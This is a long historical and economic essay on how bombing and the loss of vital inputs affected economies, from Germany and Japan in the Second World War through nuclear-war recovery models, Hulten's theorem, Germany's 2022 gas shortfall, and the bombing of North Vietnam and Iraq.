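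Between August 1944 and January 1945, customers received 36.5 million tons less Ruhr coal than they should have, a shortfall equal to at least six weeks of normal consumption. The shortage cut production largely regardless of whether bombs had damaged a factory's own buildings. Brown Boveri's factory at Mannheim, a major source of electrical transformers, lost 80% of its output because it had no coal. In early 1945 Opel closed its works at Rüsselsheim and BMW its works at Munich for the same reason.

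The coal shortage also made itself worse, because the locomotives that delivered coal ran on it. The railways seized some of the coal they were carrying, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March some southern railway divisions had less than a day's supply, and locomotives that could have fetched more coal stood idle.

Production took longer to fall than the wagon figures would lead one to expect. The Survey found that total output held up fairly well through November, two months after the heavy raids began, and then fell in nearly every industry. Arms production held up longest. Military trains had priority over all other rail traffic, and arms makers were probably finishing weapons from parts they already had, much as the pump factory used up the stock in its warehouse. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably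 collapse within four to eight weeks, and Germany surrendered in the eighth week.

The Survey's directors believed that even without an invasion, the German armies would have been unable to fight effectively within a few months. They acknowledged that this never happened, because Allied troops overran the front before the collapse had its full effect there. Food was still adequate almost to the end, and the police state still controlled its citizens. After about a year of the heaviest air attacks in history, bombing alone had pushed Germany close to failing one of the three tests of survival, the ability to keep fighting.

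### Japan

Japan had to import most of its oil, iron ore and bauxite (the raw material for aluminium), and American submarines spent much of the war sinking the ships that carried them. The bombing of Japan came late and was lighter than in Europe. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) counts 160,800 tons of bombs dropped on the Japanese home islands, less than an eighth of the 1,360,000 tons that fell within Germany's borders.

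Most of the damage came in the last five months of the war. On the night of 9 March 1945, 334 American bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiaries, burned sixteen square miles of the city and killed at least 80,000 people. By then, according to *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, the blockade had cut off Japan's oil.

The Survey estimated that even without bombing, the loss of imports would have reduced war production to 40 or 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Bombing reduced output less than the ruins suggest, because many of the plants that burned already had little to work with. Refineries had no oil, and steel mills lacked ore and coke. Bombing did more harm where factories still had materials, and where it drove workers out of their homes.

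For the same reason, nobody can say how much of Japan's collapse was due to shipping losses and how much to bombing. Either might have been enough, given time. But the blockade came first, and it worked because Japan had no substitute for what it imported and could not build ships as fast as it lost them.

### What historians dispute

Most historians accept that bombing did much to bring down the German economy in the winter of 1944, but they disagree about when it began to matter and which attacks contributed most.

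The Survey called the attacks on transport the decisive blow and concluded that raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected war production. Its analysts studied ten bombed cities and found that output usually recovered within weeks, partly because most factories stood on the outskirts. They also thought the Allies had missed an opportunity by not bombing power stations. Planners had believed that Germany's grid could move electricity to wherever it was short, but German records showed that the system had no spare capacity to do this. Since the Allies never tried such a campaign, the Survey's confidence that it would have worked rests on German officials' fears.

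Tooze dates the damage earlier, to the RAF's raids on the Ruhr between March and July 1943. His main evidence is the flat stretch in the index. Davies, in *Graph(s) of the week*, notes that arms output had grown by 5.5% a month for eighteen months before growth stopped, and that German planners had the materials to increase it faster. According to HistoryNet's summary, Tooze argues that the raids left industry short of 400,000 tons of steel a month, which caused a spreading shortage of steel components. On this view, the RAF had found the right target in 1943 but then switched to bombing Berlin.

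The Survey found much smaller losses from the same raids. It estimated that steel output in the Ruhr fell by about 10%, and that firms lost more production to air raid alarms than to bombs. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since a shortfall against an ambitious plan can be large even when output drops only a little. Tooze argues persuasively that the raids helped to halt the growth of 1943. But German weapons output did not fall that year, and it rose again in 1944 once Speer moved resources to aircraft.

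Mierzejewski argues in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* that the attack on railway marshalling yards broke the exchange of coal and goods on which German industry depended, and did so more thoroughly than the attack on oil. Tooze's account of the final winter is similar. Factory closures for lack of coal support both accounts, while the tanks stranded on the Vistula are better evidence for the importance of oil. Oil mattered most to the armed forces and coal to the factories, so which attack a historian ranks as more damaging depends partly on which failure they want to explain.

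Germany had other problems too. Its steel output fell from 2.57 million tons in July 1944 to 1 million in December, and almost a third of that loss came from territory lost to Allied armies. Tooze adds that by the summer of 1944 the currency was failing, and workers had little reason to earn money they couldn't spend. The Allies also dropped over three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943. Oil and railways were probably better targets than bearings, but the Allies never attacked bearings with nearly as much force.

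In the introduction to *How the War Was Won*, O'Brien (2015) argues that the Second World War had no decisive battles and that the Axis powers lost most of their equipment before it could be used in combat. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, he counts losses at three stages: production of some weapons never began because materials were missing, bombing stopped others in the factory, and more were lost on the way to the front.

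In *How the War Was Won*, another review of the book, Group Captain John Alexander reports that the tanks and other armoured vehicles Germany lost at Kursk, the war's largest tank battle, amounted to less than 1% of its weapons production in 1943. Aircraft and anti-aircraft weapons made up about 60% of production. Between November 1942 and June 1944, the Japanese navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat and 2,754 in combat. In the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII*, O'Brien says that by 1944 the Axis was losing a quarter of its new aircraft on their first delivery flights because of poor training, fuel shortages or bad workmanship. That would account for many of the German fighters the Survey could not trace.

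Alexander finds the case persuasive but one-sided, because American bombers could reach Japan only after troops had taken the Mariana Islands, and Germany surrendered only when the Red Army was in Berlin. He also thinks O'Brien underrates Germany's losses of men in the east. Counting equipment leaves out soldiers, and Germany lost some 450,000 of them in one Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944. O'Brien's first stage is the hardest to measure because it requires estimating how many weapons Germany and Japan would otherwise have built. His evidence is strongest on losses in transit and in training. These losses depended heavily on fuel, and earlier accounts had largely overlooked them.

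### How bombed cities recovered

People who doubt that bombing has lasting effects often point to the cities of Japan and West Germany, which were thriving again within a generation. The best-known evidence is *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), in which the economists Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities to test whether a temporary disaster can permanently change a city's size. American bombers had left about 80% of these cities virtually untouched, while the typical target city lost half of its built-up area.

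They measured each city's share of Japan's population and asked how much of a wartime loss was still there years later. In simplified form, their equation is:

growth in share, 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × growth in share, 1940 to 1947 + other influences

ρ (rho) is the share of the shock that lasts. If ρ is 1, a city that shrank in the war never catches up, and its later growth is unrelated to its loss, while a ρ of 0 means the city regains everything it lost. A city's wartime growth reflected things other than bombing, such as a boom that began in the 1930s, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of that growth they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

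They estimated ρ − 1 at −1.05, which means that the typical city had fully regained its relative size by 1960. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the estimate was −0.76, which means that the typical city had recovered about three-quarters of its loss by then. By 1965 the estimate was −1.03, which again means a full recovery. Government rebuilding money made little difference.

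Most people who left bombed cities were refugees, and many may have gone home. Hiroshima is a better test because the atomic bomb killed more than a fifth of its population. It too returned to its earlier growth path. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that even the pattern of the city's districts had returned within five years.

Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) applied the same method to Germany in *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II*. Bombing had a significant but temporary effect on city growth in Germany as a whole and in the west. In the east the effect was not temporary, and Brakman and colleagues think the different economic systems after the war are the most likely reason. Bombed cities evidently do not always recover by themselves.

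Neither study can show that a country would survive such bombing during a war. Both measure population, not production, and Davis and Weinstein measure recovery only from 1947, two years after Japan surrendered, when no one was bombing the cities or sinking the ships that supplied them. Population shares also don't reflect losses common to all cities. If every city in Japan had lost half its people, each one's share would have stayed the same. Output recovered more slowly and with more difficulty than the population figures suggest. *The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó, 2012) found that West German industry was still badly dislocated in the years after the war because bombs had destroyed so much urban housing. Factories in the cities had machines they could not use until workers had somewhere to live.

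## Economic models of losing one vital input, 1962 to 2022

German industry coped with the loss of much of its ball-bearing output in 1943, but not with the loss of its synthetic fuel a year later. The American economist Mancur Olson looked for a general rule behind results like these in an article on the choice of bombing targets (1962) and a book on British food supplies in three wars (1963). He concluded that no industry is indispensable as such, because almost every product has some uses a country can't do without and others it would hardly miss. After a loss, the country gives up the least valuable uses first.

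Suppose a country burns 100 tankers of fuel a day. Farms, ambulances and the army use 20, freight uses 30, commuting 30 and leisure trips 20. If an attack removes 20 tankers, people stop taking leisure trips. If it removes 90, even the farms, ambulances and army get only half their usual fuel. Fuel seems vital because some of its uses are vital, but a small loss cuts only the least important ones.

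Olson therefore objected to input-output analysis, a standard way of choosing targets. The method, developed by the economist Wassily Leontief, records how much each industry buys from every other to make one unit of its product. The simplest version treats those amounts as fixed. VoxEU's *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson* explains that this version predicts that losing any essential commodity would be crippling only because it assumes that nothing can replace it.

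Olson's main evidence was British food. Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942, after two years of heavy submarine attacks, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months. Yet VoxEU reports that calories per person stayed about the same throughout the war, and that death rates among children and adult civilians were lower in 1942 than in 1939. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow wheat and potatoes, which feed more people per acre than cattle do. During the war the government rationed foods such as meat and butter, but never bread or potatoes. Some countries that had grown nearly all their own food did worse, either because they were poorer and so had fewer inessential uses to give up, or because their markets were too fragmented to move food to where people needed it.

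Olson expected substitution to fail when a country was poor, or when an attacker cut off nearly all of a commodity and left too little even for essential uses. His example of failure was Germany's synthetic fuel in 1944, which was already a substitute for crude oil. British food is a limited test of substitution, because half the imports still arrived and nobody knows how Britain would have managed with none.

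Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, draw on cases from three centuries, including an earlier miscalculation in the American Civil War. Confederate leaders withheld their cotton, expecting the shortage to put Northern mill workers out of work and bring Britain to their side. Britain stayed neutral and bought more cotton from India and Egypt, although many of its own mill workers went hungry first. Broadberry and Harrison find that countries under economic attack generally adapted, but at a cost, so the attacks still did damage. They also warn that the research has a "Germany bias", since most of it goes back to the victors' inquiries after the two world wars. Olson's account of the bombing has the same weakness.

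### Recovery from nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could destroy far more of an economy than submarines or bombers had, and from the 1950s to the 1980s American researchers tried to work out whether substitution would still be enough. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), Sidney Winter of RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, asked what the survivors would have to produce. He called an economy viable if it could permanently support its population, maintain its machines and buildings, and meet other urgent national needs. He worked out what the surviving resources would allow, without predicting how well people would use them. He also offered tentative judgements on how large an attack would make viability unlikely for an unprepared country.

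The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later described the same problem as a race to restore production while the country lived on what was left. In a made-up example, survivors need 100 units of goods a month and can make 70, and repairs add one unit a month to production. They must draw 30 units from stock in the first month, 29 in the second and so on, for a total of 465 before production meets their needs. A stock of 500 units is enough, but with 400 they run out in the twentieth month, when production is back to 89. A modest difference in stocks can therefore decide whether the economy recovers, which is one reason why models of such attacks can disagree so sharply.

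In *Economic Recovery*, Jack Hirshleifer (1965), also at RAND, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but thought the record of past disasters gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery. One of his examples was Hamburg, which the RAF burned in the summer of 1943. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), Hamburg had adequate electricity and gas within a few days of the last raid, and its central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months, the city had regained 80% of its former productivity.

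Hamburg had help from the rest of Germany, however, and a country that lost most of its cities at once would have no such help. Hirshleifer also found that economies can collapse with little visible destruction. In a passage from his 1963 survey, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he attributed such collapses to threats to property and the breakdown of money as a means of exchange.

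Other researchers built models of the whole American economy. Hill (1987) reviewed them for FEMA, the US government's disaster agency, in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* and found that most of the early ones were optimistic. In one, an attack killed about 90 million people and destroyed 34 to 41% of the country's capital stock, but the survivors' standard of living was still close to that of the late 1950s.

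Hill's review describes how Wright and Smith modelled the same attack under two assumptions about substitution. When every industry needed its inputs in the same proportions as before the war, the surviving factories could produce nothing, because some input was always missing. When industries could do without some of their usual inputs, nearly all the surviving capacity was usable.

Another of Hill's reservations was that the early models assumed away problems of management, money and taxation. Later models tried to include these. In a 24-month simulation, surviving factories were enough for recovery only if the government had prepared and managed resources well. In another, from 1980, people's psychological reactions held the economy back once damage passed a threshold.

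### Two studies of attacks on oil refineries

German fuel production was the vital target that bombers had managed to cripple, so an attack on American refineries was a natural case to study. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) examined it as one of several cases. OTA limited the attacker to ten missiles, each with several warheads, and had a contractor look for damage that would take a very long time to repair. Refineries suited this purpose because they were few and took a long time to build. The contractor did not try to raise or lower the number of deaths.

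The attack would have destroyed 64% of American refining capacity and killed five million people, according to Physics Today (1979). A similar American attack would have destroyed 73% of Soviet capacity. OTA doubted that the damaged American refineries could be repaired and expected a fuel shortage lasting years, partly because many of the people who knew how to build or run a refinery would be dead. It still considered recovery possible. It was more confident about the Soviet Union, where it expected shortages, especially of food, but no threat to the survival of the economy or the political system.

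*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a later study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It used a modified version of the 1980 model that FEMA had commissioned, which had shown a psychological threshold. The model consists of hundreds of equations that update one another step by step. If fuel runs short, for example, fewer supplies reach the oil fields, so fuel becomes scarcer still. Unlike most economic models, it doesn't assume that supply and demand balance.

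Sastry and colleagues simulated three attacks. One destroyed 60% of the population and 40% of industry. The smallest hit only commercial ports and the plants that refine and store liquid fuel. The third hit those targets and some manufacturing, such as electronics, metals and heavy machinery. They found that 1 to 2% of the Soviet arsenal could be enough to collapse the American economy. Most of the population could starve within months, and the survivors might live at a near-medieval level for decades.

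The disagreement with OTA is partly about the size of the loss. OTA's attack left 36% of refining capacity, which a government could plausibly reserve for farms, freight and the armed forces. The MIT attack also targeted fuel stores and ports, so the country lost much of its reserve fuel and its best chance of importing more. The MIT model also has an energy threshold below which an economy can't produce enough fuel to keep its own fuel industry going, because producing fuel takes fuel.

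The two studies also differ on substitution. The MIT model combined products, treating steel and aluminium, for instance, as a single supply of metal. Sastry and colleagues admitted that this made the economy look more adaptable than it is. They corrected for it only in energy, because little could replace liquid fuel in transport. The correction is reasonable, since a diesel truck can't run on coal, but it made the model least flexible in the sector that was attacked. The result therefore depends on how quickly people could have converted vehicles, moved freight to other kinds of transport or gone without.

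Sastry and colleagues rightly criticised an earlier, more optimistic model from the Stanford Research Institute. Its 1973 report predicted full recovery within about fifteen years, whether the Soviet Union used 4% or 20% of its arsenal. The modellers acknowledged that they had built steady recovery after the first two years into the model. In their simulation of an attack on refineries, national output fell to 22% of its pre-attack level in the second year and jumped to 61% in the third. The jump happened largely because they had assumed that lost equipment takes two years to replace, so most of the refineries came back at once.

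A model in which the economy must recover can't show whether recovery is likely. *Nuclear Crash* has a milder form of the same problem, because it set out to find the smallest attack that would bring the economy down. In its favour, its main results leave out fallout and panic, which would have made the outcomes worse. Sastry and colleagues asked readers to treat their results as suggestive and to look at trends instead of exact numbers. Nobody has been able to test either forecast, and the answers differ mostly because the teams made different assumptions about substitutes, stocks and repair.

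### Hulten's theorem and large losses

Economists now have a compact way to show how much depends on substitution. They usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small loss, it implies that

percentage of output lost ≈ cost share × percentage of the input lost

An input's cost share is the fraction of an economy's total costs spent on it. If fuel makes up 5% of costs and the economy loses 1% of its fuel, output falls by about 0.05%. The reasoning is close to Olson's. Firms buy fuel until the last litre adds about as much to the value of their output as it costs, so losing that litre lowers the value of their output by roughly its price.

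Hulten's theorem applies only to small changes in an economy that uses its resources efficiently. A small loss of fuel may only prevent some leisure trips, but a large loss also takes fuel that is worth far more than its old price. If a supermarket chain and the whole electricity industry each had sales worth 4% of a country's output, the theorem would give them equal weight. But shoppers could go to another shop if the chain closed, whereas most other businesses would stop without electricity. The Marginal Revolution blog post *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) raises a similar doubt about oil, since sharp rises in its price came before almost every American recession even though the oil industry is a small part of the economy.

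A standard formula for larger losses is

Y = [(1 − s) + s × q^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output after the loss, as a fraction of output before it.
- s is the input's share of total costs before the loss.
- q is the fraction of the input that is left.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily other inputs can replace the one that is lost.
- r carries no extra information and only keeps the formula short.

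Economists call this version normalised because Y and q both equal 1 before the loss. More exactly, σ measures how far firms shift between inputs when relative prices change. If the price of fuel doubles relative to other inputs, firms cut their use of fuel relative to those inputs by about 29% when σ is 0.5, but by only about 7% when σ is 0.1.

Now take an input with a 5% cost share, half of which is lost, and let σ be 0.5. Then r is −1 and q^r is 2, so

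Y = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 2) = 0.952

Output falls by 4.8%, almost twice the 2.5% that Hulten's theorem gives. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Two columns use a special form of the formula, Y = q^s when σ is 1 and Y = q when σ is 0.

| Input lost | Hulten's theorem | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 10% |
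| 50% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 31% | 50% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 11% | 31% | 86% | 90% |

The last column assumes fixed proportions, the assumption Olson objected to. In the other columns, losing a tenth of the input barely reduces output. It may be impossible to tell from such a small disruption whether σ is 2 or 0.5, since output falls by about half a percent either way. After a 90% loss, however, output falls by 7% if σ is 2 and by 31% if it is 0.5. A country that has often coped with small shortages therefore can't be confident of coping with a large one.

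Under this formula, an input is indispensable if σ is 1 or less, because output then falls to zero when the input does, however small its cost share. If σ is above 1, the economy can lose the whole input and keep producing. With a σ of 2 and a 5% cost share, it would lose about 10% of its output.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to account for effects like these. When an input is hard to replace, its price soars as it becomes scarce and its cost share rises. In the worked example it goes from 5% to 9.5%. Hulten's theorem uses only the share before the loss. The next term in the approximation allows for the change, and for the formula above it gives

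ln Y ≈ s × ln q + ½ × s × (1 − s) × (1 − 1/σ) × (ln q)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is Hulten's. The second is negative when σ is below 1, and so makes the loss larger. In the worked example, the two terms together give a loss of 4.5%, close to the exact 4.8%. But if σ is 0.1, they give 13% when the full formula gives 31%, so even the corrected approximation fails for a big enough loss.

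Real economies have many industries that supply each other. In Baqaee and Farhi's general version, the damage also depends on how those industries are linked and on whether production becomes less efficient at a smaller scale. They estimated that such effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

Using one number for σ is a simplification, since the first few litres of fuel are easier to replace than the last few. The value of σ also depends on time. A factory may have no alternative to gas this week but several by next year, once it has bought new boilers. The formula also leaves out stockpiles and assumes that the remaining input goes to whoever can use it best.

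### Germany without Russian gas, 2022

Germany nearly provided a test of these ideas after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2021 gas supplied 27% of Germany's primary energy, and 55% of that gas was Russian (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). European governments were debating whether to stop buying Russian energy, and Russia might stop selling it anyway.

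Eleven days after the invasion, nine economists published *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), a forecast of how much a sudden stop in Russian energy imports would reduce German output. They expected Germany to replace Russian oil and coal with imports from elsewhere, but only part of the gas, so that gas use would fall by about 30%. They put the loss at between 0.5 and 3% of national output, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020. They used a model of many industries based on Baqaee and Farhi's work and, as a check, a simple formula for the whole economy like the one above.

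Many people in business and politics found this absurdly low. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked at the end of March whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) quotes the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, warning that whole branches of industry would have to close and calling it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work. Some economists were also more pessimistic than Bachmann's team. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said in April that a stop could leave output up to 5% below its earlier projection for the year. Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim estimated a loss of up to 12%.

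The formula shows how reasonable people could disagree so widely. Before the war, Germany spent about 1.2% of its national income on gas, so s is about 0.012.

| Fall in gas use | Hulten's theorem | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 12% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.7% | 27% | 43% | 55% |

If gas use falls by 30%, a σ of 0.1 gives a loss near the top of Bachmann and colleagues' range. A σ of 0.05 gives a loss of 12%, the same as Krebs's worst case, although he used a different method. Nobody could have measured σ precisely enough in March 2022 to tell 0.05 from 0.1. The losses in the bottom row would have been disastrous at any of these values of σ, which is why it mattered so much that Germany could buy gas from other countries.

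Russia reduced its deliveries through the main pipeline in June and stopped them around the end of August. Moll and colleagues found that Germany replaced much of the missing gas with imports from other countries. It also cut its gas use by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Output in energy-intensive industries fell a lot, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Some chemical firms made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, and bought it abroad instead. The economy went through a mild recession that winter and then stagnated.

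That is much closer to the forecast of Bachmann and colleagues than to the gloomier ones. It was also an easier test than the one in their forecast, because Germany had almost six months to fill its gas stores and find other suppliers, and the winter was mild. According to an analysis described in ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023), the country could also have withstood a stop to Russian gas in April 2022. That may be right, but two of the analysis's three authors had worked on the original forecast. National output also understates the cost, because Germans paid far more for imported gas and had less to spend on other things.

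In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, a comment on the study by Moll's team, the economist Tarek Hassan (2023) praised the forecasters but gave the government some of the credit. He pointed out that such forecasts assume prices still give people a reason to adapt. Germany could easily have capped the price of gas, which would have removed much of the reason to save it. Instead, it subsidised 80% of each household's previous gas use and charged the market price for the rest, so a family that turned down the heating saved the full price of every unit it didn't burn.

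## Attacks on power grids and leaders, 1965 to 1999

Germany got through the winter of 2022 partly by buying from other countries what it could no longer get from Russia. North Vietnam relied far more heavily on foreign supplies in the 1960s, when the United States bombed it. The main campaign, Rolling Thunder, ran from 1965 to 1968. Its aims changed over time, but the most important were to cut the flow of men and supplies to South Vietnam and to break the North Vietnamese government's will to fight.

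### North Vietnam's fuel, weapons and electricity

In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, proposed destroying North Vietnam's fuel stores. The country had no oil wells or refineries, according to *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study that draws on the Pentagon's secret history of the war. Nearly all its fuel came by sea from the Soviet Union, and 97% of its storage capacity was at thirteen sites. The Joint Chiefs expected the system to recover very poorly from an attack.

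The raids began on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70% of North Vietnam's bulk fuel storage within a month. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the raids had failed. Tankers unloaded offshore onto barges, and more of the fuel arrived in drums, which were easy to disperse around the country. The Pentagon's historians found no evidence that North Vietnam had ever run short of fuel.

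Drums could replace North Vietnam's fuel storage tanks, but not plants that produced fuel, such as Germany's synthetic fuel plants. The refineries that supplied North Vietnam were in another country, where American bombers could not attack them.

Modern industry produced only about 12% of North Vietnam's national output of $1.6 billion. At the end of 1965 the Joint Chiefs listed only 24 industrial sites worth attacking, and 18 of those were power stations. Small workshops made grenades, mortars and rifles, but everything heavier came from the Soviet Union or China. In December 1967 JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, reported that North Vietnam's allies had sent almost $1.6 billion in aid since the bombing began, more than four times the value of what the bombs had destroyed.

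A state that imports its weapons has little war industry to lose but must keep its supply routes open, which Japan could not do in 1945. North Vietnam managed it, partly because it needed to send so little to the South. The CIA and the office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that communist forces there needed 10 to 15 truckloads a day from outside. American aircraft were destroying 20 to 35% of the supplies that crossed Laos. At the higher rate, getting 15 truckloads through meant sending about 23 (15 ÷ 0.65), and the roads could carry several times the existing traffic. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, arguing that North Vietnam could not replace what it lost on the way.

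Air force officers blamed the failure on political limits. Early in 1966, bombers were still barred from hitting almost 80% of North Vietnam's modern industry. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), the air force's official history of the first two years, says the service had never operated under so many restraints. The slow start gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies. But President Johnson relaxed many of the limits in 1967, with little effect on the war.

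The power stations were among the targets he approved. By the end of May 1967, bombing had destroyed 85% of North Vietnam's generating capacity (Griffith 1994, *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*). The government brought in about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations, and kept the most important users supplied with electricity. It asked foreign embassies to turn off their air conditioners. Many factories went back to hand tools. The CIA concluded that industrial production had fallen but that the country could fight on.

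The bombing still did serious harm. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee study cites an estimate of 52,000 civilians killed, and by 1968 around half a million people were repairing damage. North Vietnam could spare them because many of its farm workers had too little to do. Most of the study's evidence comes from the government's own analysts, which lessens the concern that it was biased because the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, was a well-known critic of the war. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who had recommended the fuel raids, told senators in January 1967 that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow to the South.

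The economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared 584 districts of Vietnam and found that by 2002 the heavily bombed ones were no worse off than the others in poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. Like Davis and Weinstein's work on Japanese cities, the comparison can't show losses the whole country shared, and it describes Vietnam more than 25 years after the war ended.

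### Warden's five rings

John Warden, an American air force colonel, thought bombing could still win wars if it struck at the centre of the enemy's system. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his staff at the Pentagon drafted the first plan for an air campaign against Iraq. He set out the theory in *The Enemy as a System* (1995), which sorts every state into five concentric rings:

1. the leaders and their communications
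2. "organic essentials", above all electricity and fuel
3. infrastructure, meaning transport and most industry
4. the population
5. the armed forces

Warden puts leaders at the centre because he thinks only they can make concessions. The inner rings also contain far fewer targets, since a state has one or two top leaders and a few dozen essential plants but many bridges, factories and people. If an attacker can't reach the leaders, damage to the other rings may persuade them to give in or leave them unable to continue. Warden wanted to strike several rings at once. Fadok calls this "parallel" attack and describes it as a way to paralyse the enemy physically.

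Warden put less weight on spreading shortages than the industrial web theorists of the 1930s had. He accepted that destroying the power system might have little short-term effect at the front, but he expected most governments to make concessions once they lost it, so his theory depends on how leaders react.

Warden made some large exceptions. A government might hold out if the stakes were very high, and most governments probably think the stakes are that high when an enemy is bombing their capital. He also conceded that killing a leader had become difficult, and that a whole people could fight on if they saw no hope in surrender.

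Some of Warden's historical examples are weak. He wrote that a few bombs near Muammar Gaddafi had driven the Libyan leader to make concessions. But in 1988, two years after that raid, a Libyan intelligence officer helped to blow up an airliner over Lockerbie. Warden also noted that Germany resisted until Hitler died, but by then Soviet troops were fighting in the middle of Berlin.

### Iraq's grid and government in 1991

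The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 43 days. The strategy was to paralyse the leadership's ability to command, according to a Pentagon account quoted by Human Rights Watch. Planners also hoped that blacking out Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on the country.

Iraq had about 9,500 megawatts of generating capacity, and its highest recorded demand was about 5,160. Aircraft and missiles hit eleven power stations in the first two days, and most of central and southern Iraq went dark. Some engineers shut down plants that could still run, either to protect the equipment or in the hope of avoiding more bombs. By the end of the war about 88% of capacity was out of use, and the rest was in small plants that could probably supply only their own areas. Griffith gives a lower figure for what remained, under 300 megawatts, or about 3% of the pre-war total. Both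 figures could be right if most of the surviving small plants had no working connection to the national grid.

This took about 280 of the war's more than 40,000 strikes. But no hard evidence shows that the blackout hampered the government or turned people against it. The Pentagon maintained that losing power in the first days made it harder for Iraq to respond to attacks. That is plausible for air defences that had to switch suddenly to backup power, though nobody has separated this effect from that of bombing the air defences themselves.

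Griffith had seen the backup power himself. Iraqi forces shot down his aircraft on 19 January and held him in Baghdad until March. Most of the places he saw had no electricity. But the underground headquarters of military intelligence had light, heating, ventilation and a kitchen, and its power never failed while he was there. At another intelligence building, the guards ran a generator when they needed power, and he rode down to his cell in a lift. An American army doctor was captured near the end of the war, and surgeons in Baghdad couldn't operate on her at first because they had no power.

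About 850 strikes hit leadership and communications targets. President George H. W. Bush did not want killing Saddam to be an open aim, so planners targeted places where he might be. He moved often and survived. His speeches continued on the radio, and on 25 February he was apparently still able to order his army out of Kuwait. The telephone and cable network had more alternative routes than the planners expected. As they looked for new places to cut it, their list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150.

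On 13 February bombs hit a Baghdad bunker that American planners believed to be a command post. Families were sheltering inside, and Iraqi officials said 200 to 300 civilians died, including over 100 children. The American commander then insisted on approving every target in central Baghdad himself, and attacks on leadership sites almost stopped for a week.

The army's fuel supply survived too. Iraq lost more than 90% of its refining capacity, but its troops had weeks or months of fuel in stock, and most of them were sitting in trenches. The loss of the refineries could have mattered if the ground war had gone on for months, as the planners feared it might, but it lasted only a hundred hours. The army collapsed because of the direct attacks on it. Strategic targets received only about 15% of the strikes, and most of the rest hit Iraqi forces. When coalition troops advanced, many front-line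 divisions gave way with little or no resistance.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much harder to bomb than its grid, whose power stations could not be hidden or moved and had no spares. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in 1981, Iraq worked on three methods of enriching uranium at once and spread the work over hidden sites. Coalition planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraqi crews had also moved equipment out of buildings before the bombing.

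### Water, disease and repair in Iraq

Clean water and sewage treatment depend on electric pumps, so the harm to civilians continued after the ceasefire. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016) recounts that a United Nations team described conditions in March 1991 as "near apocalyptic". A Harvard team estimated that the war had damaged 17 of Iraq's 20 generating plants, 11 of them beyond repair. Four months after the fighting ended, Iraq was generating only 20 to 25% of its pre-war capacity, less than half of pre-war peak demand. The Harvard team also found sharp rises in cholera, typhoid and child malnutrition.

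Greenpeace counted about 2,300 civilians killed directly by bombs, but many more people died later of disease. Griffith cites one estimate that the loss of electricity caused 70,000 deaths, and another, by Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau, that 100,000 people died of disease after the war. The blackout can't account for all of these deaths, because sanctions held back money and spare parts, the government repaired Baghdad before other places, and it was fighting uprisings in the north and south. But the planners had relied on a quick repair, expecting Saddam to fall and a new government to let the coalition restore the power.

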